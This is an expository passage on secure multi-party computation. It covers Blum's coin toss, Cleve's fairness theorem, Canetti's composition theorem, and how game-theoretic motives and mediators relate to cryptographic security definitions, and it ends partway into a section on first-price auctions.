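Blum's protocol for tossing a coin over the telephone is one of the simplest protocols to which the whole definition applies. Alice picks a random bit and sends Bob a commitment to it. Bob replies with a random bit. Alice opens her commitment, and the result is the exclusive-or of the two bits. If Bob does not send a valid bit, Alice treats his bit as 0. If Alice does not open her commitment properly, Bob reports an abort. In the ideal world, the trusted party tosses the coin.

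Suppose Bob is corrupted and the trusted party's coin has come up 1. The simulator must produce a conversation with Bob's program that ends in 1. It commits to a random bit and waits for his reply. If the exclusive-or of the two bits is 1, it opens the commitment. If not, it rewinds Bob and tries again. Bob's reply can't depend on a bit he can't see, so each attempt succeeds about half the time, and Lindell shows that the probability of failing *n* times in a row is below (2/3)^*n* once *n* is large enough. The simulator can force the result only because it can rewind Bob, and a real attacker can't rewind an honest person.

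Suppose Alice is corrupted and wants a 1. She commits to 0 and opens the commitment only if Bob sends 1. The simulator takes her commitment and tries both possible replies on her program to learn that she committed to 0 and which reply makes her refuse to open. If the trusted party's coin is 1, the simulator sends Alice a 1 and tells the trusted party to continue. If the coin is 0, it sends her a 0 and tells the trusted party to abort. In both worlds Bob gets a 1 half the time and an abort the other half.

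Blum's protocol is therefore secure with abort, even though Alice can make sure that Bob never ends up with a 0. The simulator can reproduce her attack only because step 4 of the ideal execution lets the adversary see its output and then withhold the other party's. If step 4 were removed and Bob always had to get a bit, he could, for instance, toss a coin himself whenever Alice refuses to open. Alice could then make his bit a 1 three quarters of the time by refusing whenever the result would be 0.

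### Cleve's theorem

Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that in every two-party protocol of this kind, one party can bias the other's output by quitting at the right moment. If the protocol has *r* rounds and an honest party always outputs a bit, the quitting party can move the probability of a particular result at least 1/(8*r* + 2) away from one half. With ten rounds, this is at least 1/82, or about 1.2 percentage points.

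Suppose that in each of *r* rounds Alice sends a message and then Bob does. At any moment, each party has a default, the bit it would output if the other sent nothing more. A party can calculate its default from the messages it has received so far, so each new message may change the recipient's default. Before the first message the two defaults are independent, so they agree half the time if they are fair coins. (If Bob's is not fair, Alice can bias his output by never sending anything.) After the last message the defaults are the final outputs, which always agree. The 2*r* messages therefore raise the probability of agreement from 1/2 to 1, and at least one of them raises it by 1/(4*r*) or more.

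Say this is Alice's message in round *i*. Let *a* be her default just before she sends it, *b* Bob's default without the message, and *b*′ his default with it. Alice has two ways to cheat:

- To push Bob towards 1, she follows the protocol until round *i* and calculates *a*. If *a* is 1, she sends the message and then quits, so Bob outputs *b*′. If *a* is 0, she quits at once, so he outputs *b*.
- To push Bob towards 0, she does the opposite, sending the message if *a* is 0 and quitting at once if *a* is 1.

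She sends the message when she wants Bob to agree with her and withholds it otherwise. The biases of the two strategies sum to Pr[*a* = *b*′] − Pr[*a* = *b*], which is the increase in agreement, so one of the strategies has a bias of at least 1/(8*r*). If the crucial message is one of Bob's, he can do the same to Alice. Cleve's proof averages over all 4*r* such strategies, plus the one in which Alice never starts. This gives a slightly smaller bound of 1/(8*r* + 2), but it does not require assuming that the first defaults are fair.

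A cheating party only has to run the honest program, look at one bit and stop, so no assumption about hard mathematical problems can prevent the attack. The theorem also extends to larger groups if half the parties may be corrupted, because one half can play Alice and the other half Bob.

More rounds reduce the bias. Cleve described a protocol that tosses *r* coins one after another and takes the majority. A quitter can spoil only one toss, which matters only if the others are almost tied, so the bias is of order 1/√*r*. This was the best known result for more than twenty years, until *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, by Moran, Naor and Segev, gave a protocol with a bias of at most 1/(4*r* − *c*) for some constant *c*. The protocol has a special round whose position neither party knows. Before that round they learn nothing useful, and after it quitting is essentially pointless, so a cheat has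 to guess when it comes. The protocol's bias matches Cleve's lower bound of order 1/*r*, so that bound is the best possible.

### Complete fairness and security with abort

A protocol has complete fairness if the corrupted party gets its output only when the honest party does too. In the ideal world, this means the adversary has no option to abort. The trusted party replaces a missing or invalid input with a default and sends both outputs at the same time. A group with an honest majority and a broadcast channel can compute every function with complete fairness, but two parties cannot, since they cannot toss a coin with complete fairness.

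Cryptographers responded by weakening the ideal world. Moran and colleagues trace the usual definition for settings without an honest majority directly to Cleve's theorem. Step 4 is included because the trusted party has to allow what no real protocol can generally prevent. Only fairness is lost. A corrupted party still learns only its output, chooses its input without knowing the honest party's, and cannot make the honest party accept a wrong result.

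The problem predates the definition. Gordon traces it to 1980, when Even and Yacobi argued that two people cannot fairly exchange signatures on a contract, because one of them must be the first to have enough information to produce the other's signature. Blum suggested a way around this in the same year. Both parties send their signatures encrypted, then reveal the keys one bit at a time. Whoever quits is only one bit ahead, and needs about half as much computing as the other to find the rest of the key.

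Gradual release of this kind does not fit the ideal world, although it seems fair. The protocol cannot specify when a party should stop waiting and start searching for the remaining bits of the key, because the other party could then quit just before that point. The honest party therefore has no well-defined output, which the definition needs for its comparison. The partial fairness that Goldwasser and Levin proposed in 1990 allows a corrupted majority to quit, but requires that when it quits, its odds of knowing the result have improved by about as much as everyone else's.

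Moran and colleagues use a compromise that Katz had suggested. It keeps the ideal world completely fair and lets a test distinguish the two worlds with probability up to 1/*p*, where *p* might be a thousand. For a coin toss, this limits the bias to 1/*p*. Neither this definition nor security with abort is stronger than the other in general.

Cleve's theorem also rules out complete fairness for the exclusive-or. If Alice and Bob could compute it fairly, they could toss a fair coin by feeding in random bits. Gordon thinks this is probably why nobody asked for years which functions could be computed with complete fairness. In 2008 Gordon and colleagues found that some can, including the millionaires' problem if the list of possible fortunes is not too long. Rabin had used a similar technique in 1981 to exchange two secret bits, in a protocol where quitting tells the other party what it needs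 to know. Another way around Cleve's theorem is to assume that the parties are rational instead of malicious.

### Building large protocols from small ones

Canetti's composition theorem makes the definition more useful by letting cryptographers prove the parts of a protocol secure separately, so they don't have to prove every protocol from scratch. It uses a mixture of the real and ideal worlds called the hybrid model, in which the parties send each other messages as usual but can also call on a trusted party for certain subtasks.

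Suppose a protocol π securely computes a function *g* in the hybrid model, where a trusted party computes the functions *f*₁ to *f*ₘ, and protocols ρ₁ to ρₘ securely compute those functions in the real world. By the theorem, if the parties run the matching protocol ρ wherever π calls the trusted party, the combined protocol securely computes *g* in the real world. For a garbled circuit, one can therefore assume that a trusted party hands Bob the keys for his input bits, prove the rest of the protocol secure, and then replace the trusted party with any secure protocol for oblivious transfer.

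The proof divides an attack on the combined protocol into pieces. One piece covers the run of ρ and counts as an attack on ρ alone, by an adversary who already has everything the attacker saw before ρ began. The definition includes *z* mainly to represent this prior information. Since ρ is secure, a simulator can produce a state that looks just like the attacker's state after a real run of ρ. The proof then resumes the attacker's program from this simulated state and runs it against the rest of π.

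The theorem requires that the parties run only one subprotocol at a time and finish it before they go on. Canetti gives an example of what can happen otherwise, in which Carol is supposed to learn Bob's input and Bob is supposed to learn Alice's. In the hybrid model, a trusted party first passes Bob's input to Carol, and then Alice sends hers to Bob. This is secure because Bob has to decide what Carol will get before he hears from Alice. The problem arises when the trusted party is replaced by a subprotocol that takes several rounds, but in which Alice's part ends after the first. If she sends Bob her input as soon as her part ends, he is still exchanging messages with Carol and may be able to make Carol's output depend on Alice's input, although both protocols are secure by themselves.

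Many protocols run at once on a network. *A unified framework for analyzing security of protocols* (Canetti, 2000) therefore proposed a stronger definition, under which a protocol stays secure alongside any others running at the same time. The definition became known by the title of the paper's 2001 version, *Universally Composable Security*. It adds an environment, an algorithm that represents everything else going on in the system. The environment chooses the parties' inputs, receives their outputs, and can exchange messages with the adversary at any time during the protocol. A protocol is secure if for every adversary there is a simulator such that no environment can distinguish the real world from the ideal one.

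This makes the simulator's job much harder, because it can't rewind the environment. The simulators for Blum's coin toss fail for this reason, and without an honest majority the parties need outside help. Canetti, Lindell and colleagues (2002), in *Universally Composable Two-Party and Multi-Party Secure Computation*, showed that a common reference string, which all parties can see and none of them chose, is enough. In the ideal world the simulator makes up the string and can hide a secret in it, which gives it the advantage it used to get from rewinding. In the real world somebody still has to generate the string without keeping such a secret.

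## Why the definition leaves motives out

The definition of secure computation refers to inputs, outputs, programs and the chance that a test can tell the real world from the ideal one, but it includes no utilities to represent what the parties want. It doesn't need them for corrupted parties because it covers every program they could run, whatever their reasons. An honest party runs only the program the protocol prescribes, so its preferences can't affect what it does.

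Utilities help people predict behaviour. If Alice knows that Bob cares only about learning the result, she can ignore any attack that would prevent him from learning it. A cryptographer doesn't need such predictions to prove a protocol secure, because the definition requires a simulator for every efficient adversary. That includes adversaries who want money, who would hurt Alice even if they harmed themselves too, or who send messages at random.

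Goldreich's 1998 manuscript defines an honest party in the ideal world as a function *C* with *C*(*I*) = *I* and *C*(*I*, *O*) = *O*, which passes on its input *I* and output *O* unchanged. In the real world, an honest party must run the program the protocol prescribes. Every security proof therefore assumes obedience to the protocol, along with the hardness of certain mathematical problems.

### Three things no protocol can prevent

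Goldreich's ideal world lets corrupted parties do the three things no real protocol can prevent: refuse to take part, replace their inputs, or stop early.

Nobody can force a party to take part. If a party doesn't, the trusted party uses a default input for it or, when there are only two parties, reports that there is no result.

A party can also enter a false input, as Yao's millionaires could, so Goldreich sees "no way to talk of the correct input". Halpern and Teague show how lying can benefit a party. Suppose several people want to know the exclusive-or of their private bits, and Alice enters 0 although her bit is 1. Everyone receives the wrong answer, but Alice knows that her lie flipped it, so she flips it back and is the only one who learns the correct answer. A trusted party could not prevent this unless it could check the inputs.

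A party can receive a message without sending one at the same moment, so one of two parties gets its result before the other and can then quit. In Goldreich's ideal world, the trusted party always answers the first party first, and only the first party can stop it from answering the other. If the second party quits before getting its output, it has learned nothing, which amounts to not taking part. Goldreich (2019), in *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, also mentions avoiding the problem by computing only functionalities that give an output to a single party.

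Even a trusted party cannot make people take part or tell the truth, but it could prevent early stopping by sending both outputs together. Cryptographers allow all three behaviors, but early stopping is the only one they allow because of Cleve's theorem.

The definition is useful even to someone who cares about motives, because it limits what a cheater can gain. Suppose Alice is considering whether to cheat in a secure protocol that everyone else follows. Cheating cannot get her noticeably more than she could get in the ideal world by staying away, lying about her input or stopping early. Whether any of these would benefit her depends on what she wants, which the definition leaves open. Because cheating is limited in this way, some equilibria that need a trusted party survive when a protocol replaces it.

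### The case for ignoring motives

Designers seldom know what the participants want. Katz has worked on rational parties himself, but warns that a designer cannot always assume any knowledge of their utilities, and that it is unclear how rationally most people behave. To some extent, he writes, treating players as malicious amounts to treating their utilities as completely unknown, so the designer does not have to guess them.

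In the 2019 survey, Goldreich argues that the only assumptions anyone can justify about an adversary concern its computing power. The adversary acts after the designers have finished, so it will look for attacks they did not foresee and try to put the system into unusual states. A designer who relies on a utility function assumes something about the adversary's strategy, because the function determines which attacks are worthwhile.

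*Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Lindell and Pinkas, 2009) gives an example of how a designer can misjudge what a participant wants. Alice takes part in an auction and receives an encrypted message that contains a rival's bid. The designer assumes she could profit only by reading the bid, and so chooses an encryption scheme that she cannot break. But Alice may only want to bid slightly more than her rival, and with some encryption schemes she can turn an encryption of $100 into an encryption of $101 without knowing either number. The ideal world rules this out even if nobody anticipated it, because Alice must give the trusted party her bid before she learns anything about the others.

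Some gains from cheating also come from outside the protocol. Hospitals that analyse their patient data together all want the analysis to be right, but an employee might sell patients' records, or a drug company might pay one hospital to spoil a study of its product. A utility function that covers only the protocol's results would leave out both payments.

Motives also make it harder to build large protocols from small ones. *Rational Protocol Design* (Garay, Katz and colleagues, 2013) points out that many frameworks for rational parties have no known counterpart to Canetti's composition theorem. Protocols for rational parties typically assume a broadcast channel or secure channels, and the paper shows that such protocols would fail if a secure broadcast protocol replaced the broadcast channel. A broadcast protocol works only if enough parties pass on messages as instructed, and a rational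 party does that only if it benefits. Whether it benefits depends on what it can win or lose in the rest of the system, so no single proof can cover every use of the broadcast protocol.

### How to compute and what to compute

Lindell and Pinkas stress that secure multi-party computation deals with how to compute a functionality, and that whether anyone should compute it is a separate question. For instance, if two people securely compute the average of their salaries, each can work out the other's salary from the result, so they should not run the protocol even though it works perfectly.

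Lindell and Pinkas describe an online shop that wants to offer each customer a personal catalogue based on past purchases. The shop and the customer could run a secure protocol in which the customer enters the purchase history and the shop enters its algorithm. The shop would learn nothing about the purchases, but its algorithm would also be private, so the customer could not see whether it raises prices for people who rarely shop around. Lindell and Pinkas propose making the algorithm public so that others can check it for unfair pricing. This deals with the shop's motive to overcharge by changing what the parties compute, and the cryptography can stay the same.

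The division between what to compute and how to compute it justifies only part of the neglect of motives. People's incentives to stay away or lie about their inputs depend mostly on the functionality, so one can reasonably treat them as part of the question of what to compute. But their incentives to stop halfway, skip a tedious check or compare shares with a friend depend on the protocol, so by this division they are the cryptographer's concern.

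### Too trusting and too pessimistic

Halpern and Teague complain that cryptographers divide participants into "good" and "bad" and expect the good ones to do exactly as instructed. They accept that this makes sense for some applications, but for others they would treat all participants as rational. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010) calls this approach more realistic because it does not assume that some parties are honest.

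How much it matters that the definition ignores incentives depends on who the parties are. Suppose a company splits a key among five of its own servers, using a protocol that tolerates two corrupted ones. An honest server is then one that nobody has broken into, and it has no interests that could lead it to deviate. If five rival companies run the same protocol, the proof still requires three of them to follow it, even though all five may have the same reasons not to.

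Katz suggests that some players might follow a protocol out of altruism or laziness. Laziness is a plausible reason because running the supplied software is easier than writing a version that cheats. It is less likely to keep players following the protocol when a lot of money is at stake, or when one person can write the cheating version and give it to everyone else.

In practice, designers do think about motives when they choose a threshold or decide whether to guard against malicious parties or only semi-honest ones. Lindell writes that protection against semi-honest parties can be enough when the parties essentially trust each other and just want to be sure that no record of their input exists elsewhere. The definition does not help designers judge what the parties are likely to do.

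The opposite complaint is that cryptographers are too pessimistic about corrupted parties. Garay and colleagues report the criticism that the standard approach ignores why parties deviate, and so may lead to protocols that defend against highly unlikely attacks. *On Unconditionally Secure Multiparty Computation for Realizing Correlated Equilibria in Games* (2013) likewise says that security against malicious parties may be "unnecessarily strong" for players who deviate only when it serves their interests.

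Guarding against every possible adversary adds work to protocols and makes some goals impossible. The compiler of Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, for instance, adds a zero-knowledge proof to every message only because somebody might deviate. In Byzantine agreement, a group has to settle on a common value even though some members may cheat, and no protocol can ensure this if half or more of them are malicious. Groce, Katz and colleagues found in *Byzantine Agreement with a Rational Adversary* that this limit does not hold for an adversary with certain natural kinds of preferences.

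Garay and colleagues replace the worst-case attacker with one that has preferences and loses utility for each party it corrupts, but they still assume that uncorrupted parties follow the protocol. If that loss is large enough compared with what the attacker gains from violating privacy, there is a secure protocol for every function, with no limit on how many parties the attacker may corrupt. Halpern and Teague's complaint applies to this model as much as to the standard one.

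### Why the two models are incomparable

Katz calls the cryptographic and game-theoretic viewpoints incomparable, meaning that a protocol can satisfy either and fail the other. Shamir's secret-sharing scheme, for example, meets the cryptographic requirements, but rational participants may withhold their shares.

Conversely, suppose Alice and Bob compute the average of their salaries with a protocol in which a nonsensical message from Bob leaves both with a negative number. If Bob wants to know the average, he has no reason to send such a message, so following the protocol can still be an equilibrium. But the protocol fails the cryptographic definition, because a trusted party that accepts only valid salaries would never return a negative average. This flaw matters if someone like Bob might want to sabotage the result.

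Even complete fairness does not guarantee that rational parties will take part. Groce and Katz, in *Fair Computation with Rational Players*, discuss a case in which Alice and Bob each have a random bit and want the exclusive-or. Being the only one with the right answer is worth 1, being the only one without it is worth −1, and every other outcome is worth 0. If both use a completely fair trusted party, both get the right answer and a utility of 0. If Alice stays away, both have to guess, and each is right half the time. Alice's expected utility is then

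¼ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) + ½ × 0 = 0.

Alice is no worse off guessing than using the trusted party, so she would stay out if running a protocol took any effort. Suppose instead that each party values the right answer at ½ when both get it. Using the trusted party then gives Alice ½ and guessing gives her only ⅛, so she has a good reason to take part.

Lindell and Pinkas derive the usual guarantees from the ideal world. The table lists these guarantees, along with truthful inputs and participation, which no trusted party can ensure. It also shows who has to obey for each one to hold.

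| Guarantee | Does the definition give it? | Whose obedience it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Yes, except for what the output reveals. The trusted party sends each party only its own output. | The party with the secret, and enough others to keep the number of corrupted parties within the threshold |
| Correctness | Yes, for the inputs that the parties enter. Nobody can corrupt the trusted party. | The party that relies on the result, and enough others to keep within the threshold |
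| Independent inputs | Yes. Everyone sends an input before anyone gets an output. | The party whose input others might exploit, and enough others to keep within the threshold |
| Fairness | Only with an honest majority. Otherwise a corrupted party may take its output and stop. | More than half of the parties, or, if there are only two, whichever gets its output first |
| Truthful inputs | No. A corrupted party may enter any input it likes. | Each party, for its own input |
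| Participation | No. The trusted party uses a default input or reports that there is no result. | Each party, for itself |

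## 2000 to 2008: replacing a mediator, and the question of truthful inputs

Game theorists have their own trusted party, called a mediator, who gives each player private advice on how to play, which they may ignore. Economists had looked for ways to do without a mediator since at least the early 1990s. In 2000 cryptographers showed that two players could replace it with a secure protocol. To prove this, they had to explain why selfish players would follow the protocol, which the definition of security takes for granted.

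### What a mediator adds

Katz explains mediators with another small game, in which two players can each give way (C) or press on (D). Each does best by pressing on while the other gives way, but if both press on, both get nothing.

| | Bob plays C′ | Bob plays D′ |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays C** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Alice plays D** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one player presses on and gets 3 while the other gives way and gets 1. In the third, each player tosses a coin to decide, so all four outcomes are equally likely and each player gets 1.5 on average.

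A mediator can do better than the coin tosses. It picks one of the three outcomes other than D, D′ at random, then tells Alice only her action and Bob only his. If Alice's advice is D, she knows that Bob's is C′, so following it gives her 3, the most she can get. If her advice is C, Bob's is equally likely to be C′ or D′. Following it gives her an average of (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, and playing D instead would give her (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, so she has no reason to switch. The same holds for Bob. If both follow the advice, each gets an average of (1 + 3 + 2)/3 = 2.

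Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. It is a probability distribution over combinations of actions. A mediator draws one combination and advises each player to take their action in it, and no player gains by departing from the advice while the others follow theirs. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' actions are independent.

The advice has to be private, because if Alice could see that it was C for her and C′ for Bob, she would press on and get 3 instead of 2. Dodis and Rabin remark that privacy is the goal in cryptography but only a means in game theory, and here it gives the players a reason to follow the advice.

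In Katz's game, the players could also get 2 each by tossing one coin together to decide who gives way. Dodis and Rabin use a version in which private advice is worth more. Both players get 4 if both give way and 0 if neither does. If only one gives way, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. A shared coin gives each player 3 on average, and the mediator gives each 3⅓. A badly designed mediator might instead pick with equal probability among the three outcomes in which at least one player presses on. Following it is still an equilibrium, but each player gets only 2 on average, less than the 2.5 they would get by tossing separate coins.

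### Why cheating in the protocol does not pay

A mediator is a trusted party that computes a random functionality with no inputs and gives each player a separate output as advice. The players can therefore run a secure protocol to generate the advice themselves, and then play the game. Economists call this kind of conversation before a game cheap talk, because it does not directly affect the payoffs and binds nobody.

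Suppose first that the protocol has complete fairness and tolerates *t* corrupted parties. Suppose also that the advice is a *t*-resilient equilibrium, meaning that no coalition of up to *t* players can deviate together in a way that benefits any of its members. Katz observes that the protocol can then replace the mediator. Say a coalition of up to *t* players deviates, during the protocol, in the game or in both, while everyone else runs the protocol and plays the action it gives them. The coalition cannot gain, for the following reasons:

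1. Treat the coalition as the adversary, and count the actions its members finally play as the adversary's output. The other players' outputs are the actions they received and played.
2. Because the protocol is secure, there is a simulator that deals with a real mediator instead and produces the same outputs, as far as any efficient test can tell.
3. The payoffs depend only on these outputs, so they must be nearly the same on average in both worlds. Otherwise the payoffs would serve as a test. In Katz's game, a player's average payoff is the sum of the probabilities of getting at least 1, at least 2 and at least 3. If the averages in the two worlds differed by 0.3, at least one of these probabilities would differ by 0.1 or more, and checking for it would tell the worlds apart.
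4. The simulator is itself a way for the coalition to deviate with a mediator present. No such deviation benefits any member, because the advice is a *t*-resilient equilibrium. The deviation in the protocol therefore gains them at most a negligible amount.

This argument turns a security proof into a statement about selfish players, even though the proof assumes that the parties outside the coalition are honest. Dodis and Rabin point out that a game theorist checking for an equilibrium makes the same assumption, testing whether Alice gains by deviating while everyone else follows the protocol. The difference is that the game theorist then repeats the check for every other player or coalition. If none of them gains, each has a reason to follow the protocol as long as it expects the others to.

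Alice and Bob still need a reason to hold that expectation. If each expects the other to ignore the conversation and toss a coin, then ignoring it is also an equilibrium.

Step 4 leaves a negligible gain because a player might, for instance, guess an encryption key. Cryptographers therefore use the computational Nash equilibrium, in which all strategies are efficient and no efficient deviation gains more than a negligible amount. For two players, the limit on computing power is essential. Bárány proved that two players with unlimited computing power can achieve by talking only what they could achieve by a lottery over the game's Nash equilibria, so they cannot get the payoff of 3⅓ in the second version of the game. He also gave a protocol that works without this limit but needs at least four participants.

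Complete fairness generally needs an honest majority, so two players have to manage with less.

### Punishing a player who quits

Security with abort is enough for two players, as Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, proved in 2000. They also gave an efficient protocol for drawing the advice. In Katz's game, it begins with a public list of the three pairs (C, D′), (D, C′) and (C, C′):

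1. Alice shuffles the list, encrypts both actions in each pair separately, and sends Bob the result. Both of them know the key for encrypting, but only Alice has the key for decrypting.
2. Bob picks one of the encrypted pairs at random. He turns Alice's action in it into a fresh encryption of the same action, so that she will not recognise it. He adds a random number to his own action, which this kind of encryption lets him do without decrypting it. He sends both back.
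3. Alice decrypts both. The first is her advice. The second tells her nothing, because she does not know Bob's random number. She sends it to him, and he subtracts the number to get his advice.

This version is secure only if both are semi-honest. The full protocol adds simple zero-knowledge proofs and takes five messages.

In step 3, Alice learns her advice first and can refuse to send Bob his. In most computations Bob could do nothing more, but here they still have to play the game, so he can punish her by choosing the action that minimizes her best possible payoff. In Katz's game this is D′, which gives Alice 1 if she gives way and 0 if she doesn't. If she had not quit, she could have expected 1.5 with the advice C and 3 with the advice D, so quitting lowers her payoff either way.

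The same holds in any two-player game. If Alice does not quit, following her advice is her best response to what Bob might do, given what she can infer from it about his advice. If she quits, Bob plays the strategy that makes her best response worth the least, so she cannot do better by quitting than by following the advice. This is true for each piece of advice separately, which matters because Alice sees hers before deciding whether to quit. Bob has no reason to cheat either, because Alice punishes him in the same way if he stops before she has her advice.

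Dodis and Rabin use their version of the game to show that a milder response to quitting would not work. In Katz's version, Bob normally plays C′ two thirds of the time, and if Alice quits, he might play it with the same probability without any advice. Alice would then quit whenever her advice was C and play D, getting 2 on average instead of 1.5. When her advice was D, she would stay and get 3. Overall she would average 2⅓, compared with 2 if she followed the protocol.

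Dodis and colleagues conclude that if secure two-party protocols exist, the players can achieve the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium without a mediator. They note that early stopping is a problem in cryptography but not in game theory, because the players always have to act in the end. This holds only if a game follows the protocol. If Alice and Bob only want to know which of them is richer, Bob has no later move with which to punish Alice for stopping early.

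### When punishment fails

Bob may not want to carry out the punishment. Katz illustrates such empty threats with a seller who names a price and a buyer who then decides whether to buy. At the high price, a sale is worth 10 to the seller and 1 to the buyer. At the low price, it is worth 5 to the seller and 6 to the buyer. Without a sale, both get 0. If the buyer threatens to refuse the high price and the seller believes it, the seller's best choice is the low price, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. But once the seller has named the high price, refusing would cost the buyer 1, so the seller has little reason to believe the threat.

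The threat in Katz's game of giving way is credible because if Bob presses on after Alice quits, she does best to give way, and he gets 3, his highest payoff. In other games, holding a quitter to the lowest possible payoff can hurt the punisher badly. Dodis and Rabin describe Ben-Porath's remedy, in which the other players switch to the Nash equilibrium that is worst for the quitter, so nobody gains by backing out of the punishment. But this punishment may be milder, so it only works for correlated equilibria that give each player at least as much as that player's worst Nash equilibrium.

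With three or more players, the others may not know whom to punish. One of three players, for example, might spoil the protocol without either of the other two being able to tell who did it. Katz reports that Abraham, Dolev and Halpern proved this obstacle is unavoidable in general, although some correlated equilibria can still be achieved without a mediator.

Coalitions make punishment even harder. Suppose Carol secretly tells Alice to quit. The action that hurts Alice most may benefit Carol, who looks innocent. Carol is also supposed to help carry out the punishment, and may sabotage it. The group therefore needs a joint strategy that prevents any coalition of up to *t* players from getting any of its members more than they would get with the mediator. If a correlated equilibrium has no such punishment, then in general no protocol can replace its mediator when complete fairness is impossible.

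Punishment is also hard to define when players have private information that affects their payoffs. In an auction, for instance, the other players do not know what the item is worth to a cheater, so they may not know which punishment would hurt the cheater most.

Sometimes a group can exclude a cheat instead of punishing it. If a player can spoil a protocol only before anyone has learned anything about the output, and everyone can see who did it, the others can start again without that player and use a default input in its place. Each restart removes at least one player, so the process ends. Dodis and Rabin show that a coalition then gains no more by spoiling the protocol than it could by refusing to give a mediator an input.

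### Keeping players from comparing their advice

The carry-over argument treats a coalition as a single adversary that sees all its members' advice. But some equilibria hold only if the members cannot compare their advice. They may agree on a plan beforehand, but each must act alone after hearing from the mediator. Dodis and Rabin note that some games have equilibria of this kind but none that withstand players who compare their advice.

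Replacing the mediator with a protocol can destroy such an equilibrium, even if the players have no other way to communicate. Most cryptographic protocols require players to send numbers that look random. Carol could choose hers so that the last digit tells her partner what her advice was, and nobody else would notice. The definition of security does not count this as an attack, because it assumes that corrupted parties share everything anyway.

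In 2005, Lepinski, Micali and shelat found "collusion-free" protocols, which leave no room for hidden messages. These protocols need physical envelopes that keep a message secret and unchanged until someone opens them. The same year, Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali added a ballot box that shuffles the envelopes. Their protocols give every player and every coalition exactly the power they would have with a mediator. All the equilibria with the mediator therefore survive, no new ones appear, and the designer does not need to know what the players want. Katz doubts that anyone could build such envelopes for use over the internet without a trusted party.

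### Would the parties tell a trusted party the truth?

The carry-over argument only preserves an equilibrium that already exists with a trusted party. When the parties have inputs, they may not enter them truthfully in that equilibrium. In Halpern and Teague's example, the parties compute the exclusive-or of their bits. Alice enters the wrong bit, then flips the output to get the right result, which only she knows.

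In *Non-cooperative computation*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005) worked out which functions avoid this problem. In their model, each party has one bit and reports a bit, truthfully or not, to a trusted centre, which computes the function on the reported bits and announces the result to everyone. Each party wants above all to get the right answer, and after that prefers that the others get it wrong. The paper compares the parties to biologists who have each deciphered part of a genome. Each wants the complete sequence in order to publish it, but would rather be the sole author. A function is non-cooperatively computable if it is an equilibrium for every party to tell the truth and believe the announcement.

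The table shows what happens with three parties if Alice has a 0 but says 1. Each cell gives the true result and then the result the centre announces.

| The other two bits | AND | Exclusive-or | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

With AND, Alice knows the true result is 0 because her own bit is 0, so she can ignore the announcement. Her lie does her no harm, but it misleads the other two if both have a 1. With exclusive-or, her lie always makes the announcement wrong, so she can reverse it to get the true result. With majority, if the centre announces 1, the true result is 0 if the others disagree and 1 if both have a 1. She cannot tell which, so she might end up with the wrong answer. Majority is therefore non-cooperatively computable, but AND and exclusive-or are not.

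Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that a function of bits is non-cooperatively computable if and only if it is neither dominated nor reversible. A function is dominated if it is not constant and some party has a possible input that settles the result, whatever the others' inputs are. It is reversible if changing one particular party's input always changes the result.

The proof relies on the fact that a liar can use a one-bit announcement in only four ways. She can believe it, reverse it, always conclude 0 or always conclude 1. If always concluding the same value is always correct, her true input determines the result, and the function is dominated unless her input never matters. If reversing the announcement always gives the correct result, the function is reversible. If believing it always does, her lie never changes the result, so it misleads nobody. In all other cases she will sometimes be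 wrong, which she wants to avoid above all.

### How much the answer depends on preferences

The result for majority assumes that parties won't accept any risk of being wrong, however much they would gain by misleading others. Suppose the three bits are random and Alice, who has a 0, says 1 and then always concludes that the true result is 0. She is right three quarters of the time, and half the time she is the only one who is right. Say the right answer is worth 1 to her if everyone has it, and a wrong answer is worth 0. She then does better by lying if being the only one with the right answer is worth more than 1.5. Dodis and Rabin state the assumption explicitly.

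For some functions, small payments can give parties a reason to report their inputs truthfully. For AND, the centre could pay a little to anyone who says 0. A party with a 0 would lose this money by lying. A party with a 1 could get it by lying, but the centre would then always announce 0, and she would not learn the true result. The payment only has to be small enough that she would rather learn the result. Shoham and Tennenholtz show that arbitrarily small payments work for every function that is not reversible.

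If the inputs are independent, payments cannot make the exclusive-or or any other reversible function non-cooperatively computable. A party that lies can always recover the right answer, so it can report whichever bit pays better, and if both pay the same, it lies to mislead the others. Payments do work if the inputs are correlated, so that each party can infer something about the others' bits from its own. The centre can then pay a party more when its reported bit fits the others' reports, which makes every function of bits non-cooperatively computable. If the centre cannot pay, it can occasionally announce a wrong result, and do so less often to a party whose reported bit fits the others'. With correlated inputs, this works for reversible functions but not for dominated ones.

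McGrew, Porter and Shoham extended the model to parties who also want to keep their own input secret and to learn the others' inputs. The 24 possible rankings of these four wishes lead to only four classes of computable functions.

Parties may also have to spend effort to find out their own input. Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz study this case, in which the burden may be searching a database, doing a calculation or revealing a private opinion. In a vote among a thousand people, one person's input rarely changes the result, so someone who would have to study the question may prefer to guess and rely on the others. If everyone guesses, a secure protocol will still correctly compute the majority of their guesses.

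Katz thinks it is a mistake to consider only functions for which telling the truth is an equilibrium, because this unnecessarily excludes many others. He suggests starting from any equilibrium of the ideal world, including one in which parties change their inputs, and requiring only that the protocol preserve it. A completely fair protocol does this whatever the parties' preferences. Halpern and Teague, by contrast, restrict their protocols for selfish parties to functions in Shoham and Tennenholtz's class.

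### An auction that collects false bids

In a sealed-bid first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. Suppose Alice and Bob are the only bidders, and each knows only their own value for the item. Each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If Alice bids her true value, she gains nothing even when she wins, so she bids less.

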